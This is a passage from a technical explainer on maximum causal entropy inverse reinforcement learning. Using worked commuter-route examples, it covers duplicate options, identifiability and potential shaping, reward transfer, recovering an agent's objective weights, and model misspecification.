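Duplicates also distort the weights. If drivers treat the two copies as one road, they still take it on 57.6% of trips. The model can match this only by making route B less attractive, and both fitted weights change from −1 to −1 + log 2, or −0.31. With three copies they become +0.10, which would mean that drivers enjoy both kilometres and tolls. The drivers' preferences are the same in each case, and more data would not correct the error.

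Exact copies are rare on a good map, but near-copies are unavoidable when a demonstrator moves freely through space. A robot arm, for example, can always pass a cup a millimetre further to the left. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how people respond to similar options. Online participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group was shown two equally short routes, one around each side, plus a route through the obstacle as an attention check. A second group was shown the same routes and two more on the right that were equally short.

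In the first group, 47.5% of participants chose the left route. The exponential model predicts that the additional routes would reduce this to 23%, but 41% of the second group chose it, a statistically significant difference from the prediction. That group had only 37 people, though, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, and similar options may still have had some effect.

### Models that allow for similar options

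Bobu and colleagues suggest dividing each trajectory's exponential by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

P(τ) ∝ exp(θ · f(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′),

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′, and s is large when the features of τ and τ′ are close. If s is 1 for identical routes and 0 for all others, the two copies of route B share a single exponential and their combined share returns to 0.576.

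The researchers also simulated demonstrators with known rewards, half of whom followed the new model and half the standard one. Each model recovered the rewards better from demonstrators who followed it. The standard model learned too little from demonstrations in crowded parts of the feature space, where many alternatives were almost as good, and too much from those in sparse parts. These simulations do not show which model describes people, so the evidence for the new one comes mainly from the small online study.

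The correction depends on which routes count as similar. People may group routes by a feature the analyst did not record, such as which side of an obstacle they pass. When Bobu and colleagues withheld two such features from the program, their model still did better than the standard one on demonstrators that followed their model, but they warn that it may not always do so.

They also found that similarity matters when a program cannot list every trajectory and has to estimate Z from a sample. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers inferred each person's preferences repeatedly with different samples. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the new model's answers from a single demonstration varied less than the standard model's with samples of 10 to 100 trajectories. With 300 or more, the difference was not significant. When the researchers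 pooled the demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent at the smallest sample size.

Transport researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. Recursive logit shares the weakness of MaxEnt IRL, so Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, who introduced it in 2013, also proposed a "link size" feature that measures how much routes overlap on a given road. Nested recursive logit, which Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger published in 2015, lets the size of the shocks vary from road to road. The generalised causal entropy of Mai and colleagues has the same effect. With their parameter μ(s), the value of a state becomes

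V(s) = μ(s) log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / μ(s)),

which is the expected highest total when the shocks in state s are μ(s) times their usual size. If two streets are nearly the same, the driver has few reasons to prefer one on any given day, so μ(s) should be small.

Mai and colleagues fitted this model to 1,832 taxi trips, using link size and the number of connecting roads to estimate μ(s). It gave a typical held-out trip about 12% more probability than standard MCE IRL did. It predicted at least 90% of the route correctly for 67.1% of trips, compared with 63.5% for standard MCE IRL. These gains are modest, but they suggest that overlap affects drivers' choices.

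### Entropy as ignorance

So far the entropy term has described how the demonstrator chooses, but it can also describe what the analyst does not know. On this reading, the analyst knows only the feature expectations and wants the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss. As in the game between the forecaster and her opponent, this is the maximum-entropy forecast when the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened (log-loss).

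Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, give a short proof for a single choice, and the same argument works for MCE IRL. Without discounting, the log-loss on a trajectory is V(s₀) − θ · f(τ), plus a term for the demonstrator's luck that averages to zero under any policy. Therefore, for every policy with feature expectations f̃, the expected log-loss is

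V(s₀) − θ · f̃.

This is the same number whichever of those policies the demonstrator follows, and it equals the causal entropy of the fitted policy. If the demonstrator follows the fitted policy, any other forecast has an expected loss higher than that entropy, because no other forecast does as well as the true probabilities. Any other forecast therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss.

This argument requires no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses. She might be perfectly rational or choose at random. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the utilities in their model should be interpreted as "potentials" for working out a probability distribution, which suggests that they make no such assumption. But they also say in the same paper that the method offers a softened version of optimal decision theory, which suggests that it describes how the demonstrator chooses.

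The guarantee applies to the true feature expectations, which a sample of trips only estimates, and it holds only for log-loss. Grünwald and Dawid show that other ways of scoring a forecast lead to other kinds of entropy. Mai and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for their generalised model too, using a loss that weights states differently. Since both models have a worst-case guarantee, having one cannot determine whether a route that overlaps with another should get a third of the trips or a quarter. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They point out that worst-case reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating.

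The guarantee also fails when the environment changes. Suppose the commuter's trips average 27 minutes and $1.80, and the toll bridge then closes. With the fitted weights, the model predicts that she will take the ring road from the free bridge 70% of the time. But her old averages are consistent with any figure from 25%, as in policy B, to 100%, as in policy A. If she follows policy B and keeps her habits, the 70% forecast has an expected log-loss of 0.99, while a 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 whatever she does. The model's prediction therefore no longer has the smallest worst-case loss.

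### Entropy as a description of behaviour

To predict what the commuter would do without the toll bridge, the analyst has to assume that the commuter really chooses by the exponential rule and will keep doing so with the same weights. Gleave and Toyer present the method as a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Their demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, which lets the analyst treat poor actions as random mistakes. If the demonstrator does choose this way, the weights describe the demonstrator's own trade-offs, and the analyst can use them in new situations. Neither conclusion follows from the ignorance reading, in which the weights are only multipliers that make the averages match.

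Data can contradict the behavioural reading. Suppose the analyst has 100 trips in the proportions of policy A. The commuter took the ring road on all 40 trips over the free bridge. The model gives this a probability of 0.7⁴⁰, or about six in ten million, so she almost certainly doesn't choose by the rule, at least with these features. For an analyst who uses entropy only to express ignorance, the same pattern is information that the two averages left out. They could add a feature for it and fit again.

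Many applications use the method in both ways at once. An analyst may justify the formula by the worst-case guarantee and then report the weights as preferences. The guarantee does not support that second step, which needs separate evidence that people make a mistake less often the more reward it loses, in roughly the proportions the model requires.

### Which trained agents fit the model

The exponential rule is a hypothesis about people, but some computer programs follow it by design. Rawat and Rust describe one example, soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017. It learns to maximise the sum of reward and σ times the entropy of its choices, where σ is the temperature. Once it has converged, its policy is exactly the MCE policy at that temperature. When σ is close to zero, it nearly always takes the best action, and when σ is very large, it chooses almost at random.

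An analyst who studies such a program can therefore be sure of the noise model if they know the temperature and use the right features, transitions and discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that behaviour alone does not separate the temperature from the scale of the reward, so the analyst has to get the temperature from outside the data. Programs that store their values in a neural network, or that stop training early, fit the model only approximately.

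Most other trained agents do not fit the model. An agent that always takes the best action makes no mistakes, and one with a fixed error rate makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward as often as mistakes that lose little. An agent that counts an entropy bonus only for the current step does not fit either. It chooses by an exponential rule but ignores its later randomness when planning, so it lacks the MCE agent's preference for the road with the fork.

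The demonstrators used to test MCE IRL mostly fall outside the model as well. The simulated mechanic of 2010 had Gaussian noise in his values, which gives probabilities similar but not identical to the model's. The helicopter demonstrator is closer to the model. With quadratic costs, the MCE policy is the optimal control plus Gaussian noise that is larger in directions where errors raise the cost less. Ziebart and colleagues added noise to an optimal controller, which produces an exact MCE demonstrator only if the noise has this shape.

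Mai and colleagues used an agent that followed an optimal policy on a grid of 25 squares, where every square except the goal had a reward of −10. Standard MCE IRL gave several of the other squares rewards close to the goal's, and it gave the agent's trajectories far less probability than the generalised model did. At least part of this failure probably came from how the researchers fitted the model, rather than from the mismatch between an optimal agent and a noisy model. Multiplying the true rewards by a large number makes the MCE policy almost optimal, so the standard model should have been able to fit this agent much better than it did.

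## What does a recovered weight mean?

The fitted weights are easy to overinterpret, even when the demonstrator chooses by the exponential rule and the analyst has the right features.

### One more unit of a feature

When transitions are deterministic, one extra unit of feature k, with everything else equal, multiplies a trajectory's odds by exp(θₖ). For a commuter with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar, an extra minute multiplies a route's odds by 0.905 and an extra dollar by 0.82. Ten extra minutes multiply them by 0.37. The effect on the probability depends on the route's original probability. Ten extra minutes lower a probability of 50% to 27%, but lower one of 95% only to 87%.

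With random transitions, the odds of a whole trajectory also depend on luck, so the weight has to be read from the odds of actions. For two actions in the same state,

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = θ · [φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)] + γ(E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, b]).

The first term is the immediate difference in features, and the second is the difference in expected soft value. If the commuter can't return to the same state, an extra unit attached to action a itself still multiplies the odds of that action by exp(θₖ). A unit she may or may not encounter later has a smaller effect.

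The weight is −0.1 per minute throughout, but the effect of ten extra minutes on the odds of her choosing the free bridge depends on where they are added. Ten more minutes on the bridge itself would multiply those odds by 0.37. Roadworks at the bridge divert her onto a 40-minute side road one time in four, so ten more minutes on the side road would multiply the odds by exp(−0.25), or 0.78. Ten more minutes on the city-centre road beyond the bridge would multiply them by 0.87, because she can take the ring road instead.

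### Units and importance

A weight of −0.1 per minute is equivalent to −6 per hour, and −0.2 per dollar is equivalent to −0.002 for each cent. The predictions are identical, so whether the weight on time is larger than the weight on money depends on the units.

A common remedy is to standardise the features, dividing each by its standard deviation so that the weights refer to typical differences. For the commuter whose trips average 27 minutes and $1.80, the maximum-entropy weights are −0.085 per minute and −0.147 per dollar. The standard deviations are 6.7 minutes for her driving time and $1.47 for her tolls, so the standardised weights are −0.57 for time and −0.22 for tolls. Time now appears to matter more than tolls.

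Standardised weights depend on the map as well as the person. If the toll doubled to $6, the standardised weight on tolls would also roughly double, to −0.44, although she minds each dollar as much as before. They also depend on her behaviour. Suppose one commuter has a weight of −1 per dollar and another has −2, and both have the same weight on time as before. With the toll at $3, their standardised toll weights are −0.92 and −0.45. The second commuter's is closer to zero because she dislikes tolls so much that she almost never pays one, so her recorded tolls hardly vary.

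A better measure of importance is the weight multiplied by the feature's range over the available routes. On the four-route map, this gives 1.7 units of reward for time and 0.44 for tolls. The measure still applies only to one person on one map, and a feature that matters a lot to her will score zero if all her routes have the same amount of it.

### Scale and temperature

When the temperature β is not 1, soft value iteration uses

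V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The analyst can recover only θ/β, the weights relative to the noise, because doubling every reward and the temperature doubles Q and V at every step of the backward pass and leaves the policy unchanged. For example, the driver with three routes has weights of −1 on both kilometres and tolls, so her total rewards are −4, −3 and −4. With weights of (−2, −2) they would be −8, −6 and −8, and dividing by a temperature of 2 gives the original numbers. The predicted shares are 21%, 58% and 21% in both cases, so the analyst could not distinguish them with any amount of data on her choices.

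The unknown temperature cancels in a ratio of two weights from the same person. The commuter's 58 cents per minute is therefore an exchange rate: adding a minute to a route and taking 58 cents off its toll leaves its odds unchanged. (The rate is only as good as the assumption that her reward is linear in both features, and it becomes very imprecise when the weight in the denominator is close to zero.)

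Comparing the sizes of weights between people is much riskier. Suppose an analyst fits the model to three drivers.

| Driver | Weight per minute | Weight per dollar | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.10 | −0.20 | $0.50 per minute |
| Ben | −0.05 | −0.10 | $0.50 per minute |
| Carla | −0.10 | −0.05 | $2.00 per minute |

Ben may care half as much as Ana about both time and money, or he may care just as much and choose more erratically, with twice her temperature. Carla has the same weight per minute as Ana and a lower weight per dollar. She may dislike driving as much as Ana does and mind tolls less, but if her temperature is four times Ana's, she minds tolls just as much and dislikes driving four times as much. Either way, the data show that Carla would pay more than Ana to save a minute.

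An engineer who wants a car to take the best route every time needs only the ratios of the weights. A planner who wants to predict route shares needs θ/β, which the fit provides, but the fitted values predict correctly only as long as the noise stays the same. If drivers start receiving live traffic information and choose more consistently, their temperature falls, and the old weights are all too small by the same factor.

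### What the policy leaves undetermined

Even an analyst who knew the temperature and the demonstrator's exact policy could not always recover her reward. The main obstacle is potential shaping. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′) | s, a].

The new Q values are Q(s, a) + ψ(s). Every action in a state gains the same amount, so the policy doesn't change.

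Cao and colleagues proved that, in a discounted process where the policy gives every action some probability, this is the only ambiguity. For any function v, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s, a].

They also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n unknowns free, one for each state. Setting v to zero gives the reward β log π(a | s), under which no state is better than any other. A demonstrator with this reward would have no reason to look beyond her next action, but she would behave exactly like one who plans the whole trip.

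In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) give the same formula for continuous states and use a least-squares rule to select one reward from the set that fits. They call it a representative of that set. Having a unique reward is convenient for statistics, but the uniqueness comes from the rule, so the selected reward may not be the demonstrator's.

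Shaping leaves predictions unchanged on the original map but can make them wrong on another. With no roadworks, the commuter with weights of −0.1 and −0.2 takes the toll bridge on 60% of trips. Raising the potential of the junction beyond the toll bridge by 1 lowers the reward for crossing that bridge from −1.6 to −2.6 and raises the reward for each road out of the junction by 1, so all four routes keep their totals. If the city then reroutes the free bridge to the same junction, her true reward still puts 60% of trips on the toll bridge. The shaped reward puts only 35% there, because routes over the free bridge now include the increase on the roads out of the junction without the matching penalty on the bridge.

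An analyst who used only minutes and dollars as features could not have made this mistake, because no weights on those two features produce the shaped reward. Linearity therefore removes much of the ambiguity if the features are right. The remaining ambiguity is the kernel of the curvature matrix H, the set of directions in which the weights can move without changing the model's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that a direction ξ is in the kernel exactly when the reward ξ · φ is a potential shaping, apart from changes in places that are never reached. This extends results by Cao and colleagues and by Shehab and colleagues (2024) for finite sets of states and actions.

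"Never reached" here means that no policy can reach the place, because an MCE demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability. A real dataset will also lack many places that the demonstrator could have visited but didn't. The fitted weights assign rewards to those places through their features, but we can't use the data to check whether these rewards are right.

A cyclist's choice of route is an example of shaping in which the potential is height. Suppose the features are metres climbed and metres descended. The climb minus the descent equals the height difference between the start and the end, so it is the same for every route between them. Adding 1 to the weight on climbing and subtracting 1 from the weight on descending therefore changes every route's total reward by the same amount. Only the sum of the two weights affects which route she chooses, so how much of the penalty for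 crossing a hill comes from the climb and how much from the descent cannot be determined from her recorded routes.

The same thing happens when two features add up to the same constant on every route in a map. Suppose a driver has three routes with kilometres and tolls of (4, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each pair adds up to 4.

| Weight per kilometre | Weight per toll | Total rewards | Predicted shares |
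|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −4, −5, −7 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| 0 | −1 | 0, −1, −3 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 4, 3, 1 | 70.5%, 25.9%, 3.5% |

The data determine only the difference between the weights, which is 1 in every row, so she may mind a kilometre half as much as a toll, not mind kilometres at all, or enjoy them. At zero weights, the curvature is 3.1 in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls, and exactly zero in the direction where both rise together.

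Gradient descent still returns an answer. If it starts from zero, the gaps in the two features are always equal and opposite, so it ends at +0.5 per kilometre and −0.5 per toll. These weights fit perfectly, and an unwary analyst would conclude that the driver likes long routes. The exchange rate is as meaningless as the separate weights, because moving along the kernel changes it. The analyst should check that both weights in a ratio are determined before interpreting it.

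### Constant rewards

When the number of steps is fixed, a constant reward of c per step is a potential shaping whose potential is c times the number of steps left, so the data contain no information about c. The same is true in a discounted process that never ends, where the potential is c/(1 − γ) in every state.

When trips end on arrival, an analyst can estimate the constant from routes of different lengths. For example, a reward of −0.05 per road segment multiplies the odds of choosing a 30-segment route over a 20-segment one by 0.61.

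A reward recovered from tasks of fixed length may not carry over to tasks that the agent can end early. For example, if a game always lasts 100 steps, adding 0.2 to the reward at every step fits the recorded play as well as subtracting 0.2. If a new version of the game has an exit, the first reward could make a player stay and the second could make it leave immediately. The recorded games don't show whether the demonstrator would prefer to stay or leave.

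Standardising a feature can introduce such a constant by accident, because many analysts subtract the mean as well as dividing by the standard deviation. If road segments take 1.5 minutes on average and the weight is −0.1 per minute, subtracting the mean from each segment's time adds a reward of 0.15 per segment. Ten extra segments would then make a route 4.5 times as likely, even with the same total driving time. Subtracting the mean therefore changes the model unless it has a separate weight for the number of segments, which can absorb the constant.

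### Carrying weights to a new environment

An estimated reward will transfer to a new environment if the new environment's kernel contains the kernel of the old environment. Any part of the reward that the demonstrations left undetermined then has no effect on behaviour there either. This follows from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's description of the kernel, and it assumes that the demonstrator keeps the same preferences and temperature.

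The cyclist's weights satisfy the condition on any road network where her start and destination are fixed. They no longer satisfy it if she can choose between a hilltop café and one in the valley, because climbing and descending then need separate weights. For the driver whose kilometres and tolls always add up to 4, adding a route with 2 kilometres and one toll breaks the condition. The three sets of weights in the table predict that the driver will take this new route 1, 0.37 or 0.14 times as often as the first route. Observing her choices on the enlarged map would show which set is right.

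Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for rewards that need not be linear. Suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but face different transitions or have different discount factors. Each policy gives a set of equations linking the shared reward to that demonstrator's soft values. If the two settings differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. Different discount factors help because they separate immediate rewards from future ones. For example, a demonstrator with a discount factor of zero considers only immediate rewards, so her choices show how the actions in each state compare in immediate reward.

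A deadline can similarly help identify the reward within a single environment. If the reward does not change over time and the analyst knows the value of ending in each state, the last decision reveals how immediate rewards compare within a state, and earlier decisions add comparisons between states. Cao and colleagues show that these decisions determine the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator can reach every state at a common time step and her actions sufficiently vary the time she spends in each. With deterministic transitions, these conditions hold if she can stay in her starting state, she can reach every state within d moves, and the horizon is at least d + 1.

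All of these results assume that the analyst knows the policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the policies become large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, in which being in the good state earns 1 per step. In the first environment, the agent's actions do not affect where it goes. In the second, one action in the bad state makes staying there slightly more likely, and nothing else the agent does affects where it goes. The two environments differ enough to satisfy the exact condition for identifying the reward, however slight the effect of that action is.

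Suppose the analyst recovers the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward fits the first environment perfectly, since the agent chooses at random under either reward, and it fits the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent that plans with the reversed reward falls about 4.81 units short of the optimum. For comparison, being in the good state forever gives a total discounted reward of 10, with a discount factor of 0.9.

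The sign is identifiable in principle, but few datasets are large enough to detect the error. If the action raises the chance of staying in the bad state by one percentage point, the agent chooses it 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed reward. The analyst would need about 50,000 decisions in that state for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with angles that measure how different the shaping ambiguities of two environments are. If two environments differ enough by this measure, a reward that nearly fits the demonstrators in both will transfer to any other transitions. With one demonstrator, their guarantee covers only small changes to the original transitions. In practice, weights from one city may be good enough for the same city with a few altered junctions, but a very different network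 needs demonstrations from more than one city.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments are worth observing when rewards are linear. In a robotics laboratory, for example, changing an object's friction or mass is easy, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Each environment has its own curvature matrix, and the sum of these matrices over the environments observed so far shows which combinations of weights the demonstrations have covered. The algorithm first cycles through every available environment to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose curvature is largest relative to that sum, because the remaining errors could do the most harm there.

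A small example shows why the comparison has to be relative. On the original three-route map, where kilometres and tolls add up to 4, 3 and 4, suppose both weights are wrong by 0.3 in the same direction. Then the log-odds between any two routes are wrong by at most 0.3. In a city where two routes differ by 3 in the same sum, the same error shifts the log-odds by 0.9, so weights that are accurate enough for the original map may be too inaccurate for the new city.

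Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of the number of environments. They report equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared against. An environment outside the available set may depend on weights that none of the observed environments reveal, which can add an error that more demonstrations won't remove. The main theory requires a known temperature, and a wrong temperature adds an error that depends on how suboptimal the expert is under the assumed model.

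Often the analyst has only one environment and cannot get another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to proceed when the rewards that fit imply different behaviour in a new setting. Some methods use any reward that fits. Others plan for the worst reward in the set, which can be very cautious. Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average over a bounded part of the set, and they derive a formula for it. Averaging requires choosing which rewards to count and how heavily. They show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, which looks neutral, favours some policies over others. An average may be a reasonable basis for acting, but it does not measure the demonstrator's weights.

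### Recovering the weights of several objectives

Engineers often train an agent on a weighted sum of objectives, such as speed, cost and comfort. An auditor who sees only the agent's behaviour might want to recover those weights. The auditor can recover their ratios if the agent follows the exponential rule for that sum, the auditor uses the same objectives, discount factor and transitions, and no mixture of the objectives lies in the kernel. The auditor doesn't need to know the temperature, provided it is the same for the whole record. An agent that always takes the best action doesn't follow the exponential rule, and its behaviour generally narrows the ratios only to a range.

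The auditor also needs to know how the engineers scaled the objectives. Suppose they trained a routing agent on the four-route map, where trips take between 20 and 40 minutes and tolls are $0 or $3. They rescaled time and tolls to run from 0 to 1, weighted time at 0.7 and tolls at 0.3, and trained at a temperature of 0.1. An auditor who measures minutes and dollars will recover −0.35 per minute and −1 per dollar, so tolls seem to matter about three times as much as time. Multiplying each weight by its range, 20 minutes and $3, gives −7 and −3, which have the same ratio as the engineers' weights.

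If the auditor knows that the training weights added up to 1, they can recover those weights by dividing 7 and 3 by their total, 10. This also gives the temperature, 1/10, which the auditor can check against the training records. A mismatch would mean that the agent does not follow the assumed rule or that the auditor has the wrong objectives or scaling.

The weights of objectives that always change together are harder to recover. Suppose a delivery robot uses exactly 3 units of energy per kilometre, and its engineers gave distance and energy a weight of −0.5 each. Every kilometre then reduces the reward by 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 units, and the auditor can infer only this total from the robot's routes. Gradient descent from zero would return −0.2 for distance and −0.6 for energy. These weights reproduce the robot's behaviour perfectly but suggest that its engineers cared three times as much about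 energy as about distance. To separate the two, the auditor would have to watch the robot choose between routes that use different amounts of energy per kilometre, such as a flat road and a hilly one.

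## What happens when the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes?

An auditor who recovers weights from an agent's behaviour relies on the agent following the exponential rule, and most human demonstrators probably don't. They act for reasons the auditor did not record, they differ from one another, and they misjudge their surroundings. The fitting program still returns weights without any warning. These weights converge as more data is added, but they may not match what any of the demonstrators want.

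### Best-fitting weights

Let P_D(τ) be the true probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory τ, and P_θ(τ) the model's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the model's distribution fits the true one:

KL(θ) = Σ P_D(τ) log [P_D(τ) / P_θ(τ)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best-fitting weights minimize it.

Feature matching leads to these weights. Both distributions contain the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio, so

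KL(θ) = E[−Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)] − H_D,

where the expectation is over the demonstrator's true trajectories and H_D is her own causal entropy. With unlimited data, her good and bad luck average out, and the first term equals the feature-matching loss L(θ) divided by the temperature β. Since H_D does not depend on the weights,

L(θ) − min L = β [KL(θ) − min KL].

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this identity without assuming that any reward explains the demonstrator. The weights that minimise the loss therefore also minimise the divergence. If these weights are finite and unique, the estimate converges to them whether or not they represent anyone's preferences.

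For the commuter who follows policy A, the best-fitting weights are −0.085 per minute and −0.147 per dollar, and the fitted model is policy C. The loss at these weights is 1.284, which is policy A's entropy of 1.089 plus a divergence of 0.195. Observing more trips will not reduce this divergence. Fitting a commuter who follows policy B gives exactly the same weights, with a divergence of 0.386.

In both cases the model reproduces the averages of 27 minutes and $1.80 exactly. This match shows only that the program has finished, so it doesn't test the model.

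### Unrecorded features

A model is misspecified when no weights bring the divergence down to zero. A model can also reach zero with the wrong weights, which is harder to notice. Suppose the driver with three routes has weights of −1 on both kilometres and tolls, but one route has an unrecorded advantage, such as a good view, worth 1 unit of reward.

| Unrecorded bonus | Shares of A, B and C | Weight per kilometre | Weight per toll | Apparent cost of a toll |
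|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21%, 58%, 21% | −1 | −1 | 1 km |
| Route A | 42%, 42%, 16% | −1/3 | −2/3 | 2 km |
| Route B | 11%, 79%, 11% | −2 | −2 | 1 km |
| Route C | 16%, 42%, 42% | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0.5 km |

With the bonus on route A, the true total rewards are −3, −3 and −4, so the fitted weights must satisfy 2θ_km − θ_toll = 0 and −θ_km + 2θ_toll = −1. In the solution, a toll is as bad as two kilometres, although the driver minds a toll only as much as one kilometre. Route A is long and has no tolls, so fitting its popularity requires a weaker dislike of kilometres and a relatively stronger dislike of tolls.

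The bonus on route B doubles both weights, as if the driver were twice as consistent, but leaves the exchange rate correct. The bonus changes her averages by only 0.11 kilometres and 0.11 tolls per trip. This small change has a large effect on the weights because the loss is nearly flat in the direction where both weights change together.

This is the omitted-variable bias familiar from ordinary regression. When the hidden bonus is small, the error in the weights is approximately what an analyst would get by regressing the bonus on the recorded features, with each route weighted by its share of trips. A hidden feature does most harm when it tends to occur together with a recorded one. (Duplicate options on a map distort the weights in a similar way.)

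### Pooled demonstrators

Analysts often combine demonstrations from many people, as Ziebart and colleagues did with 25 taxi drivers. The weights fitted to the pooled data are usually not the average of the individual weights. Suppose people choose between two options that differ by one unit of a single feature. Half of them have a weight of 3 and choose the first option 95.3% of the time. The others have a weight of 0 and choose it half the time. The pooled share for the first option is 72.6%, which gives a fitted weight of log(0.726/0.274), or about 0.98. The average weight is 1.5, which would give a share of 82%. The fitted weight is lower because the choice probability flattens out near 100%, so the first group's strong preferences add little to the pooled share.

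Pooling can also change an exchange rate that everyone agrees on. For example, suppose two drivers use the three routes equally often and both dislike a toll as much as three kilometres of driving. The second driver chooses more consistently, so her weights are twice as large as the first driver's.

| | Weight per kilometre | Weight per toll | Cost of a toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | −1 | −3 | 3 km |
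| Second driver | −2 | −6 | 3 km |
| Pooled fit | −0.84 | −3.10 | 3.7 km |

The pooled weight on kilometres is closer to zero than either driver's own weight. Taking a ratio of weights cancels an unknown temperature only if everyone in the data has the same temperature. The same problem arises when one person is careful on some days and careless on others.

The analyst can fit a separate model to each person if there are enough trips per person, or estimate how the weights vary across people if there are fewer.

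### Nonlinear trade-offs

A linear reward makes every extra minute equally bad. Suppose instead that a driver's reward is −0.005 times the square of the minutes beyond 20, so that routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes have rewards of 0, −0.5 and −2. Each of the first ten extra minutes lowers her reward by 0.05 on average, and each of the next ten lowers it by 0.15.

| Routes on the map | Fitted weight per minute |
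|---|---|
| 20 and 30 minutes | −0.050 |
| 20, 30 and 40 minutes | −0.083 |
| 30 and 40 minutes | −0.150 |

The linear fit returns a kind of average slope over the routes available to the driver, weighted toward the differences that occur often in the data. None of the three weights is her preference, because she doesn't have a single weight per minute. The model fitted to all three routes puts 12% of trips on the slowest one, compared with the true 8%. The error grows quickly outside the recorded range. For a new route of 60 minutes, the model predicts 3.7 trips for every 100 on the fastest route, when the true figure is 0.03.

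The usual remedy is to add a feature, such as the square of the extra minutes or an indicator for arriving late. The reward is still linear in its weights, so the method still works, but the analyst has to guess which curve or threshold matters.

### Mistaken beliefs

A demonstrator may also plan with false beliefs about the world. The commuter with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar faces roadworks at the free bridge one time in four. Suppose she believes the bridge is always clear. She then takes the toll bridge on 60% of trips, whereas with correct beliefs she would take it on 77%.

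An analyst who assumes that the demonstrator knows the risk sees her accept long delays to avoid a $3 toll. The fitted weight on minutes is still −0.1, but the weight on dollars becomes −0.48. She therefore appears to value a minute at 21 cents, when she actually values it at 50. The model reproduces her choices at every junction exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from her record.

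The demonstrator may also not know about an option. If the driver with three routes has never heard of route B, she will split her trips between A and C. The fitted weights on kilometres and tolls then both grow without limit in the positive direction, because B has the lowest sum of kilometres and tolls. The analyst would conclude that she strongly prefers longer routes and higher tolls.

One response is to infer the demonstrator's errors together with her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even if the analyst prefers the simplest joint explanation. For example, a driver with weights of (−1, −1) who favours high-reward routes behaves exactly like one with weights of (1, 1) who favours low-reward routes by the same rule. Reversing two signs hardly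 makes the second explanation more complicated. The analyst rejects it because of beliefs about people that do not come from the data.

Partial knowledge of the demonstrator's errors can help a great deal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite Chan and colleagues, who found that a demonstrator with a known type of irrationality revealed more about the reward than an optimal demonstrator did. They also cite Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn people's biases from several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

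### Can a small modelling error cause a large error in the reward?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct weights. Theoretical results from 2022 to 2024 were mixed.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models of behaviour still lead to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. They assumed unlimited data and allowed any reward function. An analyst who uses the MCE model can safely be wrong only about the temperature. If the analyst only needs to know which policies are optimal, the action-based model works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The MCE model does not have this guarantee, since an MCE demonstrator may most often take a slightly worse action because it leads to more options.

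The 2022 paper also showed that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change which policies appear optimal. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that small errors of this kind would have small effects, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale where 0 means that the rewards rank policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in the opposite order and about 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If any reward function is possible, no error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

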